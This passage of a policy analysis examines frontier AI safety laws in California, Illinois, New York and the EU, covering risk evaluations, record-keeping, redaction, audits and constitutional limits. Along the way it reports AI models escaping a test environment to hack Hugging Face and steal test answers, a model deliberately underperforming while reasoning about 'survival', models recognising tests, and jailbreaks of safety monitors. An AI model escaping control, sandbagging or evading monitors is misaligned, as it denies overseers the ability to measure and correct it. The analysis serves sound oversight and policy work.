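The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but never lower them. The regulator could therefore release companies that had fallen behind, but could not bring in a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous. The bill requires the regulator to take improvements in algorithms into account, although those improvements are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. California's legislature at least acknowledged the problem, finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that it may then need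 to legislate again.

There are three main alternatives. A capability test would apply the duty to any model that can do something dangerous, such as plan an attack on a power grid. This targets the actual concern, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason to test badly. A spending test covers well-funded start-ups, but its result depends on how companies allocate their costs. Designation by a regulator is the most flexible. A White House executive order on voluntary testing left the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. But developers cannot plan around a decision the regulator has not yet made, and the regulator needs information that the developers hold.

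The EU combines several of these tests. A model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. American legislators could keep their compute threshold as a first filter and add a similar power to designate models. They should also replace the revenue test, or at least make spending sufficient by itself, because a developer with no customers can still lose control of a model.

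## What an evaluation of AI risk must contain

To evaluate a frontier model, the developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, tests what the model can do, tests the safeguards, judges the residual risk, and decides whether to go ahead. The state laws let the developer decide most of what each step involves. The EU prescribes more, mainly through a code that developers can choose to sign.

### The six steps in practice

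OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It evaluated the model under its own safety protocol, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and published the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For hacking, the steps went as follows:

1. **Identify the risks.** OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm. It concluded that such attacks take three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread damage or avoid discovery.
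2. **Set thresholds.** The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
3. **Test capabilities.** OpenAI ran one set of tests for each skill. In one set, the model attempted 15 attacks on simulated networks and managed 12, where one success in 16 tries counted as a pass. OpenAI was not certain that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.
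4. **Test safeguards.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built an automated monitor to block them. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that defeat the monitor on every kind of request, and found six.
5. **Judge the residual risk.** OpenAI listed the remaining dangers, such as attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It judged the risk of undiscovered jailbreaks low enough, mainly because they would be hard to find and it would still be monitoring the people who used them.
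6. **Decide.** A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Testers can settle some of this by experiment, such as how many attacks succeed. How much risk to accept is a judgement about other people's safety, and here the company that wants to release the model makes it. The laws differ most on how far they constrain that judgement:

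| Step | State laws | EU Code of Practice | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | The definition of catastrophic risk sets the list | Four named risks, plus a search for others | The scenarios in which harm could occur |
| Set thresholds | Framework describes how the developer defines them | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
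| Test capabilities | Framework describes how the developer assesses them | State-of-the-art tests by qualified staff | Which tests to run |
| Test safeguards | Framework describes how the developer reviews whether they are adequate | Tests of how well they work and how easily people can defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Judge residual risk | No criteria | Written criteria with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |
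| Decide | Framework describes the review before release or extensive internal use | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the criteria are met |

### The state laws bind developers to their own words

The Illinois General Assembly's text closely follows California's. It requires a large developer to publish, and then comply with, a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten topics. Besides those in the table, the topics include industry standards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and internal governance.

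The laws set no minimum for any topic. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably goes a little too far, because the laws define a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, and a court might hold that a document without any protocols is not a framework. But a thin set of protocols would meet the definition. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that SB 53 requires companies only to disclose their intentions, and notes that it does not require red teaming, in which testers attack the model or its safeguards as an adversary would.

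Companies' existing policies varied a good deal when SB 53 took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, compared twelve developers' policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The policies also differed from the law in what they considered a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds in the state laws.

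### The EU prescribes how to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red teaming. The act does not say which protocols qualify, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides much of the detail.

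Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer must define risk tiers that "are measurable" (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Under the code, testers should get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need enough time, computing power and access to do this, which can mean access to a version without safeguards. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find anyone qualified or the model is similar in safety to one it has already assessed.

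Before releasing the model, the developer compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. These must include a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. Article 55 also binds developers that do not sign, but they may show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signatories still have some room to be vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the code, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The Commission can check such a gap against the code, whereas a state enforcer has no outside text to compare it with.

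### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI had failed to follow its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The argument concerned one entry in a table of required safeguards. The entry requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for any model that is High in cybersecurity and that the company uses internally on a large scale, with no other condition. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the group said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

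OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does mention a model that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

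The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the description of the risk, not in the list of safeguards. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry would add very little. Still, OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, gave the same reading before the Midas Project did, but qualified it with "probably".

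OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but accepted weak evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. SB 53 does not require developers to treat uncertainty consistently throughout an evaluation.

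The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. An enforcer would have had to determine what the disputed entry meant and which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February, since SB 53 binds a developer only to its legal framework.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its framework under California law. The second tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, and the third tier repeats its definition of Critical. But the new document omits the safeguards attached to each level, including the commitment to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has worked out adequate protections. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" safety measures and no release while the residual risk is above an acceptable level. The company had a legitimate reason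 to write a separate document, because the two laws and the Preparedness Framework define severe harm differently. OpenAI says it will continue to follow the older framework, but an enforcer would now find it much harder to use that framework's specific commitments against the company under SB 53.

### The Hugging Face attack

Autonomy became a real concern in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reported in Fortune that month that the models had operated independently for days. OpenAI had classed the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, a model that was both High and autonomous needed the disputed safeguards. The attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model,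 had the same autonomy, but it shows how much depended on autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well.

Several experts told Nolan that the attack met the definition of Critical, which should have halted development. The wording was again open to argument, because one route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

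In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The cover of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A complaint that a company endangered the public does not depend on what the company promised in a table, but SB 53 may still become part of the case because California's unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes.

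### Vague commitments and obsolete tests

A law that holds developers to their own written commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises to spend 500 hours attacking its safeguards and to delay release if anyone finds a universal jailbreak, while another promises only "appropriate testing". If both spend 100 hours on testing and release on schedule, only the first developer, which promised more, has clearly broken the law.

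Gallagher describes a similar pattern at Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework that defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest. Two leading developers have produced thinner documents for legal purposes, so the pattern looks like a predictable effect of the law's design.

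Detailed commitments can also distort the evaluation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Legislators could avoid vague commitments by writing the tests into the statute, but those tests would soon be obsolete. In its system cards, for example, OpenAI used to report how models did on hacking puzzles at high-school, college and professional level. By February 2026 it reported only the professional ones because models had become so capable, and it had added new simulated attacks in several successive releases. A statute that named the 2024 puzzles would have required every developer to run a test that was no longer very informative.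 Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues more broadly that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength.

Numerical limits are also easy to work around. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model's rate was 49 per cent, just under the limit.

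These are good reasons to keep named tests and fixed scores out of a statute, but not to omit a standard of adequacy altogether. A legislature can require a competent evaluation without specifying how to run it, as British law has done for workplaces for decades.

### Britain's "suitable and sufficient" assessment

The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require every British employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks its work creates for employees and other people. The regulations do not define "suitable and sufficient". The employer must review the assessment if the work changes significantly or if there is reason to think the assessment is no longer valid.

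The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, sets out in guidance what it expects of a risk assessment. An employer should be able to show that it made a proper check, asked who might be affected, dealt with all the obvious significant hazards, took reasonable precautions that left the remaining risk low, and involved its workers. More serious risks require more thorough assessments. Inspectors who find an assessment inadequate can order the employer to improve it, and the employer can challenge the order before a tribunal.

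Court decisions add detail to the statutory duty. In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), a train driver had strained her hand on a newly designed control handle. The Court of Appeal held that what an employer ought to know about a danger is closely linked to what a suitable and sufficient risk assessment would have revealed. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its own poor assessment found no danger.

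In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a home carer in Glasgow slipped on an icy path on her way to a client. Her employer had assessed the danger of slipping, rated it tolerable and told staff to wear suitable shoes. The UK Supreme Court found the assessment inadequate because the employer had identified the danger but had not properly considered reducing it with attachable shoe grips, which were cheap and which other employers provided.

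Under this standard, an investigator examining GPT-5.3-Codex could have asked whether substitute tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy in a model that might be highly capable at hacking, and whether OpenAI had seriously considered safeguards that other developers used. The investigator would not have needed to interpret OpenAI's table.

Developers would not know in advance exactly what the standard requires. British employers can draw on decades of guidance and decisions, but an AI regulator would start with none. It could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance before the first assessments are due and revising it as tests improve. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online platforms to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risk from illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, published guidance in December 2024, three months before the first assessments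 were due. The guidance sets out four steps and the kinds of evidence platforms should use, with more expected of larger and riskier services.

### What the tests can miss

Even a well-run evaluation has limits, which affect what a law can sensibly require. Some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model sometimes said it suspected a test. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

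A model may also hide what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall.

Tests often understate a model's ability because the testers do not elicit its best performance. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and had to tell it to carry on. US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours, which a shorter test would have missed. For this reason, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

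The software around a model can also complicate comparisons. Irregular measured a success rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.2, an older general model. It ran the two models with different software, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap came from the models. Some tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's simulated networks, for example, were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to notice and stop an attack.

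Tests designed for one kind of model can miss problems in another. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, and that its existing evaluations had not caught this. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This response was sensible, but it depended on monitoring the model in use after the first evaluation.

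Finally, the version tested may differ from the one in use. The testers who spent 1,375 hours on OpenAI's monitor worked with earlier models. OpenAI judged that the newer model could change some results, but probably not by much. Gallagher describes a more serious case at Google, which released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode in February 2026. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the update had been running on a new model.

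### What a statute could require

A legislature cannot make these tests reliable by law, but it can stop a developer from reporting a result without the facts needed to interpret it. For each test that supports a decision to release a model or use it internally, a statute could require the developer to state:

- which version it tested, how the released version differs, and why the result still applies;
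- what tools, time and number of attempts the model had, and whether its safeguards were switched off;
- what the test cannot measure, and whether this makes the model look more or less dangerous;
- any sign that the model recognised the test or deliberately did badly;
- how the result compared with the threshold the developer had set beforehand.

OpenAI's system card already contains much of this, so the burden on a careful developer would be modest. Some details could help attackers, and the developer could give those to the regulator alone.

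In addition to disclosure, a statute needs a rule for uncertainty. Disclosure would not have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had openly admitted that it lacked a robust test for autonomy. If a developer cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability, and other evidence suggests that the model may have it, the developer should have to apply the same safeguards as if the model had it. OpenAI already did this for hacking. The rule would make some developers protect against abilities that their models lack, but it would also give them a reason to build better tests.

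A rule that any ambiguity in a framework counts against the developer that wrote it would probably backfire on its own, since the safest response would be to promise even less. It would work better alongside a duty to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of every catastrophic risk listed in the statute. Developers could not escape that duty by writing a less detailed framework, and a detailed one would help them show that they had met it.

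## What must be written down, kept and published

Investigators usually begin examining whether a developer's assessment was good enough months after the model's release. By then the developer has updated the model, some of the testers have left, and those who remain know how things turned out. Investigators therefore need a record made before anyone knew the outcome.

### What makes a record usable as evidence

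Accountants have the most detailed rules for such records. An auditor's working papers are the notes, samples and calculations behind an audit opinion. Sarbanes-Oxley, as quoted in PCAOB's *AS 1215*, requires audit firms to keep them for at least seven years, "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached". According to Open Exam Prep's study guide *3.3 Audit Documentation and Quality Management*, the papers must be complete enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what work the team did, what it found and which judgements it made. They must also show who did and reviewed each piece of work, and when.

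The audit firm has 14 days after issuing its report to assemble the final file. The PCAOB shortened this from 45 days, according to an SEC document. After that deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds a document must date it, sign it and give the reason for adding it.

These rules would need little change for AI. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent and concludes that it falls below the danger threshold. A usable file would record the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools and time it had, its full answers, the graders' scores and the person who reached the conclusion. The developer could also compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma, and send it to the regulator that day. The regulator could later confirm that nobody had changed the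 file, without having held its contents.

A record-keeping rule needs a penalty for destroying records. In autumn 2001, as the SEC began asking questions about Enron, Arthur Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers. Federal law then punished people who persuaded others to destroy evidence, but it did not fully cover people who shredded it themselves before an official proceeding began. Sarbanes-Oxley added section 1519 to the criminal code to close this gap. Under that section, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, hides or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started.

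Section 1519 would help AI regulators less than its severe penalty suggests. It covers only federal matters, so it would not apply to an investigation by California's attorney general. California's offence of destroying evidence is a misdemeanour, and it applies only if the person knows the record is about to be produced in a trial or investigation. Section 1519 also does not require anyone to create a record, so an engineer who never writes down a worrying result does not violate it.

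### The documents that AI laws require

The main documents have different readers and deadlines:

| Document | Author | Reader | Deadline | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California) | Large developer | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Five years, for redacted parts only |
| Transparency report (California) | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Public | By the day of release | Five years, for redacted parts only |
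| Summary of internal-use risk (California) | Large developer | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | None stated |
| Model report (EU code of practice) | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market | None in the AI Act itself |
| Technical documentation (EU AI Act) | Developer | AI Office, on request | Kept up to date from market entry | Ten years, by the EU representative of a foreign developer |

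The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's.

According to the text in AGORA, California's SB 53 requires a developer to keep only the information it has redacted from a published document. Nothing in the law requires the developer to keep the test results, the model's answers or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. A developer that publishes an unredacted summary could then delete all the underlying records without breaching this rule, although doing so would be risky if it expected a lawsuit.

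New York's original act would have filled this gap. It required large developers to keep records of their tests for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Accountants use a similar standard, under which records must make sense to an experienced reader with no connection to the work. The requirement apparently disappeared when New York adopted California's wording, and legislators in both states should consider adding it.

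The EU asks for much more. The technical documentation for a systemic-risk model must describe the developer's evaluation methods, the results and any adversarial testing. The model report must explain how the developer has used the model and give a "detailed justification" for treating its remaining risks as acceptable. Most of this goes to the AI Office and is not published.

### Redaction and the duty to justify it

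SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. A note might read, "Two paragraphs on ways to defeat the biological weapons filter, removed for public safety." Readers would then know that such ways exist and that the developer has written about them, which an unexplained redaction would hide.

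The developer decides which redactions are necessary, without official approval. But it must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator who obtains it can compare the redacted passages with the reasons given, and could easily catch a developer that had hidden an embarrassing result as a "trade secret".

The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, so a developer can conceal a failed test by leaving it out of the summary. This is simpler than redacting the result, because the developer does not have to explain an omission. The ban on materially misleading statements would apply if the omission were serious enough, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Requiring each summary to list every assessment, including those it does not describe, would make omissions visible with little extra work.

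### A template for reporting internal use

California and New York require regular summaries of the risks from internal use but do not specify what the summaries should contain. In April 2026, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, most of them at the think tank IAPS, published a template that would satisfy both states and the EU code (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). It covers the danger that a model acts against the developer on its own initiative and the danger that an employee steals or misuses a model. For each danger, the developer sets out the evidence on the model's or employee's means, motive and opportunity.

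For an agent that writes code inside the company, evidence on means would show whether it could break into the company's systems and hide what it had done. For evidence on motive, testers might put the agent in a situation where nobody seems to be watching and see how it behaves. Evidence on opportunity would cover the agent's permissions and how closely people monitor it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable.

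The template also sets out when to report:

1. The developer asks whether the internal system is riskier than anything it has released publicly, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If not, the template requires nothing new.
2. If it is riskier, the developer asks whether this undermines its last argument that internal use is safe. If so, it sends the regulator an update within 14 days.
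3. If neither applies but three months have passed, it sends a routine report, which catches small changes that have added up.

The 14-day limit matters because a company can use a model internally for less than three months before announcing it, though even 14 days gives a dangerous agent time to act. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A developer that reported quarterly could have started using such a model internally and announced it between two reports.

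Reports must include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and the reasons for omitting any kind of evidence. For example, the evaluation group METR skipped some sabotage tests on GPT-5 because the model's abilities were too limited for the tests to matter, and it said so. Without that explanation, readers could not have known whether METR had a good reason to skip the tests or had overlooked them.

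Developers should also record mistakes that weaken their own evidence. Delaney and colleagues point to at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, which can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. Anthropic was unsure how much one of these incidents had affected Mythos Preview. Anyone relying on that model's written reasoning as proof of good intentions would need to know about the incident.

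The template is too lenient in letting a developer argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems the public can already use. If public models become more dangerous, that argument becomes easier to make even as the actual danger grows. A regulator should also ask for an estimate of the total risk.

### Safety cases

The template calls for developers to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case explains why the test results should be reassuring, rather than leaving readers to work that out, so critics can find any weak step in the reasoning.

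Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had also introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. This puts the safety argument in writing before internal use begins, which no state law clearly requires. But the policy is voluntary, and SB 53 would hold OpenAI to it only if the commitment appears in the company's legal framework.

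A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could make the same mistake. The demand for counterarguments is therefore the most valuable part of the template, and it would work better if someone outside the product team wrote them.

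### The incentive not to write

Suppose a tester emails colleagues that a new model "could get people killed" and should not be released until the filter is fixed. If the company releases it anyway and people die, that email will probably be central evidence in any resulting lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer that testers raise such concerns by phone, which leaves no written record of what they said.

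Employees in other industries have avoided putting safety problems in writing. General Motors took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that its compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. A 2008 company presentation told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous". Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

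Google set internal chats to delete themselves after 24 hours by default, and employees often copied lawyers into sensitive emails. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company had broken antitrust law, and wrote in the ruling that it had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

Employees copy in lawyers because of attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so sending a test result to a lawyer does not make the result secret. American courts also protect documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit, but usually not those it would have written anyway. In 2020, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the causes of a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work.

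An assessment that a statute requires should therefore be available to investigators, but the frank discussion that led to it may not be. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often told the people investigating a breach to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, which made it harder for the companies to learn from the breach. An AI developer could similarly write a bland official assessment and keep the frank discussion to unrecorded calls.

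The objection is serious, but having no record is risky too. The shareholders' suit against Blue Bell's directors went ahead partly because the board's minutes did not mention listeria. A statute can also make it harder to leave things out by listing the questions an assessment must answer, because leaving one blank is then itself a breach.

### Ways to protect candour

**Confidential filing.** California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law and limits access to officials who need to know. This removes developers' fear of bad publicity but not of lawsuits, because a claimant can still demand the developer's own copy. However, independent researchers cannot check what the state receives, and the state may lack the expertise to notice a weak argument. Delaney and colleagues would put only the details of defences against insiders in a confidential annex and publish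 a summary of the rest.

**Limits on use in court.** Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, but not the use of its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what might go wrong but not its test results. Any such protection takes evidence away from victims, and companies would try to label as much as possible "analysis". The protection should apply only to private claims, not the regulator's, and should lapse if the developer ignored the danger it had identified. A more modest measure, which California adopted in its children's privacy law, is to let a company keep legal privilege over a document it gives to the state.

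**A duty to record dissent.** The auditors' standard requires working papers to include disagreements within the team about important conclusions and how the team resolved them. Under a similar rule for AI developers, leaving a safety researcher's objection out of the file would itself be a violation. The rule would also protect the researcher, who could later show that they had objected. But some staff will keep quiet if they know they will be named, and others will object to everything to protect themselves. A rule could limit both problems by covering only objections to the final decision and letting the regulator's copy omit names.

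The best combination seems to be a duty to record dissent and limited protection for those records in private lawsuits. Protection alone would do little to make anyone write down an objection, and without it, the duty would give the company's lawyers a stronger reason to discourage objections.

### How far the US Constitution lets a state compel a report

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that silence it. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that compel commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a company's own products and dealings. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly serve it without going much further than necessary. Most other compelled speech gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

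California's children's privacy law required online companies to write a report before offering any new feature that children were likely to use. Each report had to consider eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and set out a timed plan to reduce any risk. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that every covered company would have to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful material, whether or not the company found any.

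A broad reading of that ruling would endanger many other laws, including 18 state privacy laws that, according to National Law Review, require assessments of high-risk uses of data. But the court suggested that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable. It objected because California wanted companies to judge speech the state disfavoured. Assessing the risk that a model will break into a power grid is very different, though a developer might argue that a model's answers are also speech.

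The same court set a clearer limit on 9 November 2026, in a case about California's climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, but held that duties to report emissions from suppliers and customers and to publish reports on the financial risks of climate change were probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of a company's own emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate risk reports, by contrast, would have required predictions about future laws and lawsuits and value-laden judgements on a disputed political subject. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary,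 so a later court may rule differently.

The first such case about an AI transparency law is still undecided. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used for training. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and also argued that the law compels speech. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, reports. California argues that the summaries are factual information that helps customers choose between products, which is "classic commercial speech" in the attorney general's words, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure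 law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to overturn Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

SB 53 requires both factual statements and judgements. "The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks" reports a fact about the company's own product, much like an emissions figure. "The remaining risk to the public is acceptable" combines a prediction with a value judgement. SB 53 is easier to defend than the climate-risk law because it lets developers choose their own methods and does not push them towards any conclusion. It also aims to prevent deaths on a large scale, which would count as a compelling interest if strict scrutiny applied. The publication requirement would then be its weak point, because a developer could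 argue that the state should have asked for a confidential report instead.

A confidential factual record is therefore the safest thing for a state to require. Confidentiality alone is not enough, because California's children's privacy law also kept its reports from the public and still lost in court. But confidentiality helps against a claim that the state has destroyed a trade secret, and it burdens the company less than publication does. A legislature that also wants published opinions about risk should put that duty in a separate provision that the rest of the law does not depend on. The trial judge in *NetChoice* blocked the whole children's privacy law, partly because its enforcement rules depended on the reports, and the appeals court had to restore other parts of it. California could also lose its emissions reporting requirement if the trial court decides that it cannot stand without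 the part that covers suppliers and customers.

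## Independent audits of AI developers

A record of a risk assessment protects the public only if someone other than the developer checks it. Illinois is so far the only state that requires frontier developers to undergo such a check. Its audit clause closely resembles one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer must "annually retain" an outside auditor, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The text sets no deadline for the auditor's report and doesn't specify the period it must cover. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have no past year of compliance to examine, and the first full report may not appear until 2029.

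The audit clause in the Illinois act covers only section 10, which sets the rules for the framework, the published reports and the internal-use summaries, and bans misleading statements. The law firm Cooley describes it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the whole act. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires incident reporting to be audited too.

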